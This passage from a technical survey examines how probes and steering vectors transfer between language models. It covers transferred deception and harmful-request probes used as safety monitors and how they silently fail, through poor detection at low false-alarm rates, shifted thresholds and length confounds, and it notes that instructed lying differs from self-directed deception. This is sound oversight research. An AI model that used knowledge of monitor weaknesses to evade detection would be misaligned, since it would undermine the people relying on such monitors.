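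Two separately trained models have no such link, so nothing pushes them towards the same coordinates, however similar their geometry becomes.

### How close the map is to a rotation

If two models have nearly the same geometry, the translation map between them should be close to a rotation. Zhou and colleagues tested this on nine Goldfish models, which have 125 million parameters and were each trained on a single language. They fitted maps between the models on about 4,000 translated sentence pairs per language pair. On new sentences, a rotation found the correct translation 89% of the time, compared with 81% for either an affine map or a small neural network.

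The affine map had a lower squared error (0.44 against 0.69) but was worse at finding translations. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the map reduces the error by stretching the space, which distorts the angles used to find the nearest sentence.

The rotation also worked on a task it was not fitted for. Zhou and colleagues took the English model's states for one country, rotated them, and inserted them into the German model while it read a prompt about another country's capital. This raised the probability of the inserted country's capital in 85% of cases. The German model's own states for that country did so in 98% of cases, and random states in about 50%. Across five target languages, rotated states raised it in 66–85% of cases and the target model's own states in 76–98%.

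The paper describes this as flipping the prediction, but its score counts any increase in probability, however small. For each language, Zhou and colleagues also chose the first layer to replace based partly on how well the rotation worked at that layer. The result is good evidence that the rotation conveys which country is meant, but doesn't show how often the German model would give the new answer.

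In Murphy and Brostow's steering tests between language-model families, rotations worked about 90% as well as ridge maps. Normalization may be part of the reason. A model's weights can compensate for a rotation of its hidden states, but normalization prevents them from compensating for an uneven stretch, because the stretch changes different states' lengths by different factors. The angles between a model's hidden states are therefore tied to what the model computes.

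This doesn't explain why two models should have the same angles. Murphy and Brostow suggest that the Platonic hypothesis might explain it, because models that learn the same relations between concepts would arrange them in the same way. Their results with images support this only in part. They rotated "elephant minus dog" and similar vectors from four language models into Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images. Qwen3-VL then reported the new object in 87% of tests, compared with 99% for its own vectors. In image classifiers that had never trained on text, rotated vectors had only 23% of the effect of the classifiers' own vectors.

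### Tokenizers and model size

The word "family" covers several kinds of similarity, including a shared tokenizer, similar training data and architecture, and sometimes shared weights. Gorbett and Jana offer the most direct evidence about tokenizers and size. They translated one model's final hidden state with an affine map, then used another model's unchanged output head to choose the next token. The source model does all the computation up to its final hidden state, and the target model contributes only its head.

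The experiments covered 34 pairs of instruction-tuned models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Two language models rated the answers to 100 new instructions from 1 to 10. The best pairs scored 3.9 to 4.7, compared with 6.5 to 7.1 for large models running normally. Even the best pairs' answers sometimes broke down, and one about dogs' sense of smell ended by repeating "highly specialized" over and over.

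Among 23 pairs of larger models, the ratings correlated at 0.898 with how often the two tokenizers put the same token at the same position in a text, and at 0.822 with vocabulary overlap. This makes sense, because a state suited to predicting "unbelievable" is of limited use to a head that should predict "unbel".

However, the evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests. The paper's table lists 18 of the larger pairs, with only seven distinct match rates among them. Six of the seven pairs with poor results have Gemma 3 or Mistral-7B as the target, so something else about those models could be responsible. Tokenizer overlap is also the same in both directions, so it can't explain why Mistral-Nemo's states worked with Qwen2.5-14B's head (4.1) but Qwen's states failed with Mistral-Nemo's head (1.9).

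Gorbett and Jana report weak results for every source model below four billion parameters. In the published table, the models below that size have at most about one billion parameters, so the threshold could lie anywhere between one and four billion. The weakness of the source models only partly explains these results. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 4.0 on its own but only 1.2 through Llama-3-8B's head. Llama-3.2-1B scored 1.8 through the same head, although the two Llamas have identical tokenizers.

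Translation from stronger to weaker models worked better than the reverse. The table shows accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark.

| Source → target head | Source alone | Target alone | Source with target's head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → Llama-3-8B | 70% | 58% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B → Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 70% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B → Llama-3.2-1B | 58% | 42% | 58% |
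| Llama-3.2-1B → Llama-3-8B | 42% | 58% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Gemma-3-270M | 70% | 22% | 68% |
| Gemma-3-270M → Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 70% | 21% |

Most of this asymmetry arises because the source model does the reasoning. Qwen scored 68% with Gemma-3-270M's head, although that Gemma model alone does no better than guessing. The two models' tokenizers also have little in common, so a tokenizer mismatch seems to matter much less for single-letter answers than for answers several sentences long.

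### Why the middle layers scored zero

Gorbett and Jana also varied the layer, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Translated states from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the models gave 0% accuracy, while those from the last layer gave 70% in one direction and 58% in the other. They conclude that the models are compatible only in their last one or two layers. This appears to contradict the many cases in which researchers have moved probes and steering vectors between middle layers.

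The likely explanation is that the translated middle-layer states went straight to the target's output head, skipping its remaining layers. An output head isn't trained to read such states, and it would probably fail on the target's own middle-layer states too. Running that control would show whether this explanation is right. In one direction, moving back a single layer reduced accuracy from 58% to 0%.

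Gorbett and Jana also say that the middle-layer maps fit their training pairs to machine precision. A matrix with about 4,000 inputs generally can't fit 1.55 million pairs exactly, so this figure probably describes how accurately the computer solved the equations, not how well the two models match.

Tests that run the remaining layers give different results. When Kim and colleagues replaced only the last token's state with a translated one, halfway up the target model, the model chose its usual next token in 72–88% of cases, 7.5 to 27 percentage points more often than the two models agreed without translation. Zhou and colleagues found that their rotations matched translations best in layers 6 to 8 of 12. The middle layers can therefore be translated, even though the identifiability theorem doesn't guarantee this.

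### Training data, architecture and starting weights

Two models don't need to share training data for their hidden states to match. An audit of the Goldfish models' non-English data found at most 0.1% English, yet the non-English models' states matched those of the English model. CKA rose steadily as the training text for each language grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, although the models trained on more text were also larger. Languages with similar grammar matched better. English and German scored 0.82, while Chinese and Arabic scored 0.64.

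Architecture seems to matter less. Zhou and colleagues compared five models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, each from a different project and trained on a different language. Their CKA averaged 0.71, compared with 0.78 for the Goldfish models, which all have the same architecture. The comparison is rough because the two sets cover different languages. Kotama and colleagues stitched together a Transformer and a recurrent model, which also suggests that architecture is not decisive.

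Greater size may help only up to a point. Murphy and Brostow compared how 23 language models arrange the vectors that make them produce particular words. Agreement between model families rose with size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off, although under the Platonic hypothesis we would expect it to keep rising.

Shared starting weights have a much stronger effect. Probes and SAEs copied from a model often still work after that model is trained further, because the training starts from the same coordinates. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a model with a preference for owls generate lists of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model developed the same preference, but mainly when both had started from the same base model.

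Subliminal learning works through training data and changes the second model's weights. A translation map leaves both models unchanged and is fitted to compensate for differences between their coordinates. The fact that subliminal learning needs a common base model is therefore no reason to expect translation to fail between unrelated models.

### Behavioural directions across five families

*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* tests whether unrelated models represent behaviours similarly. It extracts directions for ten behaviours and topics, such as refusal and sentiment, and compares these directions across models by their cosine similarities to 300 anchor prompts.

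Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5, Mistral-7B and Phi-4 agreed closely, with an average cosine similarity of 0.79. Gemma-2's average similarity to them was only 0.19. The 0.79 is somewhat inflated because each model's layer was chosen to maximize this agreement. Classifiers trained on the other models' anchor similarities had a mean AUROC of 0.95 on those four. On Gemma, the AUROC ranged from 0.97 for mathematics to 0.56 for scientific reasoning.

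Sadeghi and Becker's ridge maps moved truthfulness and sentiment probes into and out of Gemma-3 about as well as between the other models, so Gemma doesn't necessarily lack the concepts. Its hidden states may instead be stretched differently, which a ridge map can correct for but anchor similarities can't. Murphy and Brostow's results are consistent with this, since Gemma-3's agreement with other families (0.66–0.71) was below the overall average of 0.78. These results come from different versions of Gemma, though, so the explanation needs a direct test.

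### Ridge maps between 20 pairs

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, fitted ridge maps from five larger "teacher" models to four smaller "students". They used the hidden state at the end of each question in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The paper reports a mean R² of about 0.50 but also an R² of at least 0.62 for every pair, which can't both be true of the same quantity.

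The appendix explains why the two figures differ. The 0.62 is the lowest of the 20 pairs' best scores, with each pair's best taken from 16 combinations of layers, and the 0.50 is the stated average over all the combinations. When both layers were fixed three quarters of the way up their models, the average was only 0.34. This is the most relevant figure for someone who has to choose the layers in advance, although the map behind it was apparently fitted on just 200 questions.

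Whether two models came from the same family made little difference to the best scores. The highest, 0.684, was for Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.2-1B. Armstrong and colleagues note that the smaller model learned partly by imitating larger Llamas (distillation), which may have helped. But most other pairs scored close to that. They call the remaining 19 pairs cross-family, but two of these match models from the same family. One of the two, Gemma-2-9B to Gemma-2-2B, is in the lowest-scoring group (0.62–0.64).

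Armstrong and colleagues also tried rotations, which had a mean R² of −0.56. They conclude that the models are compatible under affine maps but not under rotations. R² is a harsh test for a rotation, however. Suppose a share $q$ of the target's variance corresponds exactly to the source, the rest is unrelated, and both spaces have the same scale. An affine map can predict the average for the unrelated part, but a rotation can't shrink it, so its error there is twice the variance:

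$$R^2_{\text{affine}} = q, \qquad R^2_{\text{rotation}} = 1 - 2(1 - q) = 2q - 1.$$

With $q = 0.34$, even a perfectly oriented rotation has an R² of −0.32. Their rotation also seems to have had no offset, which would lower the score further. Zhou and colleagues' search for matching sentences is a fairer test of whether a rotation points states in the right direction.

The affine maps fitted on TruthfulQA failed badly on grade-school mathematics problems, with an average R² of −3.83. Armstrong and colleagues take this as evidence that models keep the two kinds of reasoning in separate subspaces. But R² compares the error with the variance of the mathematics states, so it would fall by 4 if a map merely got their average wrong by two standard deviations.

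Gorbett and Jana found a smaller loss with text-embedding models when they fitted maps on Wikipedia and film reviews. A news-topic classifier was 71–86% accurate on translated states, compared with 92–93% for native classifiers and 25% for guessing. A poor result on one subject may therefore reflect the text used to fit the map more than the two models themselves.

Injecting the translated teacher states into the student corrected its answers to an average of 25% of the questions that only the teacher had answered correctly. This figure uses the best of 128 combinations of layers and injection strengths for each pair, apparently chosen on the same questions, so it probably overstates the effect. The correction rate had almost no correlation with R² (−0.07).

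An informal test on models with one to three billion parameters gave much weaker results across families. A topic probe was 97% accurate when moved between two Llama models but only 71% accurate between Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, where a sentiment probe's accuracy was close to chance. The corrected CKA between families was at most about 0.2, far below the 0.76 that Murphy and Brostow reported. They averaged each word's states over many texts, which removes differences between contexts and probably explains some of the gap. The Gemma–Qwen map may also have been poorly fitted, since fitting it on the topic task's own texts reduced accuracy to 50%.

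### Screening models before transfer

Because results vary so much, Kim and colleagues tested each candidate model before building their shared space. They fitted a ridge map from the candidate to Llama-3.2-3B on 40,000 matched text positions, without labels. They then translated 4,096 new states and checked how often the nearest Llama state belonged to the same text. A candidate passed if this happened for more than 50% of the states.

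| Candidate | Correct text found | Variance explained, candidate to Llama | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 99.6% | 36% | Passed |
| Falcon3-3B | 99.3% | 37% | Passed |
| OLMo-2-7B | 98.9% | 44% | Passed |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.6% | 38% | Passed |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 4.7% | below 0 | Failed |
| Mistral-7B | 2.6% | below 0 | Failed |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.7% | below 0 | Failed |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.0% | below 0 | Failed |
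| Apertus-8B | 0.1% | below 0 | Failed |

Every candidate scored either above 90% or below 5%. The maps that scored above 90% explained less than half the variance, so a map can identify a text almost perfectly even when it misses much of the hidden state. Replacing Llama with Qwen as the reference gave the same split.

The sharp divide between scores suggests a technical cause, such as a few extremely large activations or a fault in matching text positions for certain tokenizers. If the models differed mainly in which concepts they had learned, we would expect some scores in between. Repeating the test at other layers and without the largest states would help identify the cause.

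A failed screen also doesn't show that a model is incompatible in general. Mistral-7B failed here but was one of the four models whose behavioural directions agreed. A direction averages over a hundred pairs of examples, so it can remain accurate despite errors that make individual texts hard to identify. Apertus-8B had the lowest score, but its output head was among the more successful in Gorbett and Jana's tests, with ratings of 3.9 for Qwen2.5-7B's states and 4.4 for Mistral-Nemo's. Those tests used the last layer, while Kim and colleagues used the middle one. A developer should therefore screen a new model at the layer where the tool will run, with a test that resembles the tool's task.

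## How to measure and report transfer

The phrase "alignment problem" has two meanings here. Transferring a tool means aligning two hidden-state spaces, so that a direction in one model corresponds to the right direction in the other. AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend. Both meanings apply when a developer offers a transferred probe as evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a company moves a deception probe from its old model to a new one, and the probe detects no deception. The new model may be honest, but a probe that stopped tracking deception after the transfer could give the same result, so a failed transfer can be mistaken for evidence of safety.

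### Three places where a transfer can fail

A transferred tool can fail because the map is poor, because the target lacks the concept, or because the target can't use the translated state. Testing the tool in its own model first shows whether it worked before the transfer. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) found a direction that separated lies from honest answers in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but adding it to the same model's hidden states did not produce a plausible lie in any of eight tests. If that vector also failed to steer a second model, the failure would not show that the transfer was at fault.

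To find out whether the target lacks the concept, a researcher can build a native probe there from labelled examples. If that probe is well made and is also at chance, a better map is unlikely to help. But Sadeghi and Becker found that the plain mean difference is a poor probe in Gemma, and someone who tried only that might wrongly conclude that the model barely represents truthfulness.

If the native probe works and the transferred one doesn't, the most likely cause is the map. To check this directly, a researcher can run both models on the same texts and compare the source probe's scores on the source model's own states with its scores on the translated target states. If the scores disagree, the researcher can refit the map on unlabelled text that resembles the concept texts. If this helps, the old map was at fault. If it doesn't, the models themselves may differ on those texts, for example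 because one treats a claim as true and the other treats it as false.

If a native probe scores the translated state correctly but the model still behaves wrongly, the problem may lie in how the target uses the state. The translation has carried the concept over, but errors elsewhere in the state may be disrupting the later layers. To test this, a researcher can keep the target's own state and take from the translated state only the component along a native steering vector that is known to work. If the right behaviour returns, the rest of the translated state was causing the failure.

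### What each measure can support

Every common measure supports a narrower claim than "the transfer worked".

| Measure | What a good score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | The two models arrange the same texts in a similar way | Whether any particular map or tool works |
| Retrieval | A translated state identifies its text among the others in the pool | Details on which the texts in the pool do not compete |
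| Explained variance | The map predicts most of the variation in the target's states | Concepts with little variance, and whether the target can use the states |
| Probe AUROC | The probe ranks texts with the concept above texts without it | Whether a fixed threshold works, and whether the probe detects the concept or a cue that goes with it |
| Recovered loss | The later layers predict the actual next token almost as well as before | Changes to other tokens' probabilities, and rare behaviours |
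| KL divergence from the unmodified model | All the next-token probabilities stay close to normal | Longer answers, and texts unlike the test texts |
| Steering effect | The vector changes what the target does | Side effects, and whether any push of that size would do the same |

CKA is the furthest removed from use. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives the usual linear version as

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

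where the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the two models' centred states for the same texts, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Rotating or uniformly rescaling either space leaves the score unchanged. In simple image classifiers, Almudévar and Ortega found that CKA closely tracked how well a rotation with one overall rescaling could predict one network's states from the other's. A low CKA therefore doesn't rule out a good affine map, which can also stretch the space.

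CKA can also rate untrained models as more similar than trained ones. Cárdenas Piepereit compared the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5 and got a CKA of 0.013–0.015 for the trained models and 0.81–0.82 for untrained copies with random weights. A measure based on shared nearest neighbours gave the expected order, with 0.18–0.30 for the trained models and 0.05–0.06 for the untrained ones. He attributes the CKA result to a few very large activations in the trained models. The small sample of 24 concept pairs may also have contributed, because uncorrected CKA between unrelated random vectors approaches 1 when there are far more coordinates than items.

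Recovered loss and KL divergence are closer to how the model uses the state, but they can lead to different conclusions. For example, the shared dictionary that Ognev and colleagues trained came closer to dedicated SAEs on recovered loss than on KL divergence. Loss depends only on the probability of the correct next token, while KL divergence takes into account changes in the probabilities of all tokens. Recovered loss also divides by the increase in loss from a very crude replacement, such as the average state, which makes most reasonable reconstructions look good.

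A paper should also state what the map was trained to do, because a trained stitching layer can use cues that appeared in neither network's training data, as Athanasiadis and colleagues found with image classifiers.

Behavioural scores depend heavily on the scoring rule. Nyoma's steering test first appeared to succeed in all eight cases because the rule counted any answer without the correct word as a success. Most of these answers were incoherent, such as "Snowfall" for Everest. Zhang and Xin audited 65 outputs that contained the correct answer as a substring but did not match it exactly, and found that only five were real answers. In the rest, the substring was part of something else or the answer appeared by accident.

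### Why good retrieval does not show usable content

Retrieval only requires a translated state to be closer to the right text's state than to any other state in the pool. If the pool contains a recipe, a football report and a threat, the topic alone distinguishes them. A map could lose all information about whether a text is threatening and still retrieve all three texts. It would fail only if the pool also contained a harmless text almost identical to the threat.

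Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured this difference for interpreters that describe a hidden state in words and rebuild the state from the description. The test compared the state rebuilt from the interpreter's own description with one rebuilt from an alternative description. The interpreter's own description gave the state closer to the real one in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations, but in only 60.2% of comparisons with fluent descriptions that changed one claim to something false.

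With 35 such tests, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points, so the result is consistent with guessing. Rewording a description without changing its meaning had little effect, which suggests that the interpreter was not relying on a private code. The test assumes that the interpreter's original description was true. It also covers only one interpreter reading one model, but a researcher could test a map between two models in the same way, with pairs of texts that differ only in the concept of interest.

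Even a translated state with the right details may not work in the target model. In two of Cárdenas Piepereit's three model pairs, translated states scored well on retrieval but had no detectable effect on the output. A retrieval score is also hard to interpret without the pool size. His scores of 45–50% came from a pool of 20 questions, where chance is 5%. The same scores from a pool of 3,600 would be far more impressive.

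### Controls

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Native tool built in the target | That the task is impossible in the target; it also gives the ceiling for the transfer |
| Random direction of equal size | That any push of that size has the effect |
| Map refitted on shuffled pairs | That the map scores well without matching the right texts |
| Translated state from a different text | That any translated state has the effect, whatever its content |
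| Target's own state passed through the same hook | That the code for inserting states breaks the model |
| Text held out from fitting | That the map has memorized its training pairs |

A hook is code that reads or replaces a hidden state while the model runs. Passing the target's own state through the hook should change nothing, as Zhang and Xin confirmed in their experiment. This test doesn't check the translation itself, so it could miss a mistake in pairing the two models' tokens.

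The ceiling for a transferred probe has to be the score of a probe trained on the target model, because the target may be easier to probe than the source. Tsatsos moved a probe for harmful requests from Llama-3.1-8B to a reasoning model trained from it, and AUROC fell by 0.011, from 0.908 to 0.897. A probe trained on the reasoning model reached 0.930, so the transferred probe was 0.033 below the ceiling, a gap three times as large as the drop.

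Random directions can change behaviour too. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards admitting that they didn't know the answers to trivia questions. On questions where the model had been wrong and inconsistent, steering raised abstentions by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, while random directions with the same side effect raised them by 7, 9 and 1. That effect is clearly due to the vector. Steering also corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the wrong answers to questions that the models sometimes got right, but random directions corrected 6%, 6% and 9%, so there is little reason to credit the vector for those corrections.

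A random direction is too weak a baseline for some measures. Differences between any two groups of texts tend to lie along the few directions in which hidden states vary most, so even meaningless steering vectors can resemble one another. A stricter control is a vector built from the same texts with their labels shuffled. In one of Sadeghi and Becker's model pairs, one in twenty of these shuffled-label vectors, once translated, had a cosine similarity above 0.66 with the target model's real vector.

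In a shuffled control, each prompt should receive translated states from a different prompt. Zhang and Xin swapped states only between prompts of the same length, which left 13 of their 396 prompts without a partner. Those 13 received their own states back, so Zhang and Xin repeated the control without them. Researchers should also choose the layer and steering strength without using the test texts, because picking the best of many settings on those texts inflates the score even when the map was not fitted to them.

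### A transferred probe as safety evidence

Retention ratios can make a monitor sound better than it is. Suppose a native probe has an AUROC of 0.95 and the transferred one keeps 90% of the part above chance. Its AUROC is then

$$0.5 + 0.9 \times (0.95 - 0.5) = 0.905.$$

To see what this means for an alarm, assume that the probe's scores for harmful and harmless texts are normally distributed with equal variance, and let $d'$ be the distance between the two means in standard deviations. If the developer accepts false alarms on 1% of harmless texts, the threshold has to be 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean, which gives

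$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{share of harmful texts detected} = \Phi(d' - 2.33),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. For the native probe, $d'$ is 2.33 and it detects about 50% of harmful texts. For the transferred probe, $d'$ is 1.85 and it detects about 32%. A transfer that "keeps 90%" therefore loses more than a third of the detections.

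The real detection rate could be quite different if the variances are unequal. With the same AUROC of 0.905, it would be about 62% if the harmful scores had twice the standard deviation of the harmless ones, and about 4% if they had half. Developers should therefore measure detection at the intended false-alarm rate instead of inferring it from AUROC.

The developer also has to recalibrate the threshold on the target model. If translation lowers every score by half a standard deviation, AUROC stays at 0.905, but detection at the old threshold falls from 32% to about 17%. If translation raises every score by the same amount, false alarms rise from 1% to 3.4%.

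Tsatsos found such shifts even between closely related models. On an independent set of prompts, moving the probes from four base models to their reasoning versions changed AUROC by at most 0.042. But at the same default threshold, the probes flagged 38–68% of harmless but alarming prompts, up from 29–42%. Thresholds didn't carry over between datasets either. One that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in the training set caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in the independent set.

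Recalibration requires many harmless texts typical of the target model's actual use. Out of 1,000 such texts, only about ten will exceed a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%.

A probe can also rank texts well by detecting something other than harm. In Tsatsos's main test, where safe and unsafe prompts used the same alarming words, the probes beat a classifier that used only the text by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On the independent set, the margin was as small as 0.03 for one model. A text-only classifier is an easy baseline to run, and a probe that can't beat it adds little to a keyword filter.

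The choice of harmless examples matters just as much. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) applied an English-trained probe for harmful requests to nine other languages. Transfer looked intact when the harmless examples were ordinary instructions, but it collapsed in the same languages when the harmless examples resembled harmful requests. Easy examples could hide poor transfer between models in the same way.

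Nyoma described hidden states by their similarity to 48 anchor prompts and moved deception probes between Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B, with a mean AUROC of 0.933. However, the prompts that told a model to lie were longer than the honest ones. After he padded the honest prompts to the same length with harmless filler, AUROC was still 0.87–0.90 between Qwen and SmolLM2. From Qwen to Phi-3 it fell from 0.96 to nearly zero, which means the probe ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. Phi-3 reacts strongly to the padding, so it isn't clear whether the probe had relied on length or the padding itself disrupted it.

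All of Nyoma's models also lied because a prompt told them to or set up a game that required lying. The results therefore don't show that the probe would detect a model deceiving people to pursue its own aims, the case that matters most for AI alignment.

A transferred probe also needs to do more than beat chance. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports that probes for harmful behaviour transferred with above-chance performance for all 30 ordered pairs of fine-tuned models. Within their own models, these probes had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.95. Under the normal assumption above, a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 would detect fewer than one in ten harmful cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. Before citing a lack of detections as evidence of safety, a developer should show that the probe detects known cases of the behaviour in the target model at the threshold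 planned for deployment.

### A checklist, applied to an invented result

A study that reports the ratio of transferred to native performance should also give the raw scores, because a weak native tool can make a transfer look excellent. In three of Sadeghi and Becker's comparisons, a transferred vector steered truthfulness 1.6 to 2.7 times as strongly as the native one, but only because the native one was a probe direction that barely steered the model.

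Confidence intervals can be too narrow when results are not independent. Zhang and Xin pooled 1,188 differences, but these came from three runs on the same 396 questions. The 91 model pairs in *Convergence Without Understanding* involve 14 models, so one unusual model affects 13 pairs. Resampling whole questions or whole models, instead of individual results, gives a more accurate interval.

Setting criteria in advance prevents researchers from changing the threshold after seeing the results. Sadeghi and Becker required an intermediate direction to steer at least 10% better than the mean difference. In Qwen, the gain for truthfulness was 9.6%, so they counted it as a failure.

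Reporting both directions matters most for claims that two models are similar. Almudévar and Ortega score a pair by the worse of the two directions, because one model's states may contain everything in the other's and more. A developer who only wants to move old probes to a new model can judge the translation by that direction alone, but the reverse result may help explain a failure.

An invented example is the claim "Our deception probe transfers from model P to model Q and keeps 95% of its performance," based on a native AUROC of 0.90 and a transferred AUROC of 0.88. The table shows what a full report would contain.

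| What to report | What the invented study's records show |
|---|---|
| Every pair tried, including those screened out | Six target models. Two failed a screening test, and the other four had AUROCs of 0.88 (Q), 0.74, 0.69 and 0.58 |
| Both directions | 0.88 from P to Q, and 0.76 from Q to P, where the native probe has 0.93 |
| Layers | The team chose the best of 16 layer pairs on the test texts. With the choice made on other texts, AUROC in Q is 0.82 |
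| Tokenizers | Different; matching them dropped 12% of Q's tokens |
| Fitting text | Web pages without chat markers, although the probe runs on chats |
| Raw scores beside ratios | 0.82 against 0.90, a ratio of 80%. At 1% false alarms, the probe detects 15% of deceptive answers, and the native one 30% |
| Side effects | With P's threshold, the probe flags 6% of Q's honest answers instead of 1%. (For steering, this would be the KL divergence on unrelated text) |
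| Intervals | With 100 deceptive and 10,000 honest answers, 0.77–0.87 for AUROC and 9–23% for detection |
| Criteria set in advance | Detect at least 25% of deceptive answers at 1% false alarms |

The result falls short of the study's own criterion, even at the top of the interval. The probe ranks Q's deceptive answers above its honest ones much better than chance, which could be useful for choosing answers to review by hand. But the headline result is for the best target and the best layers, and it uses a scale that doesn't show missed detections.

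Q's native probe meets the criterion, so Q's hidden states contain the information. The most likely cause of the transferred probe's poor performance is that the map was fitted on web text, which the team could test by refitting it on unlabelled chats. If they can label enough examples to train a probe on Q directly, they should use that probe instead. The transferred probe leaves 99% of honest answers unflagged, but also 85% of deceptive ones, so the absence of a flag is almost no evidence that an answer is honest.
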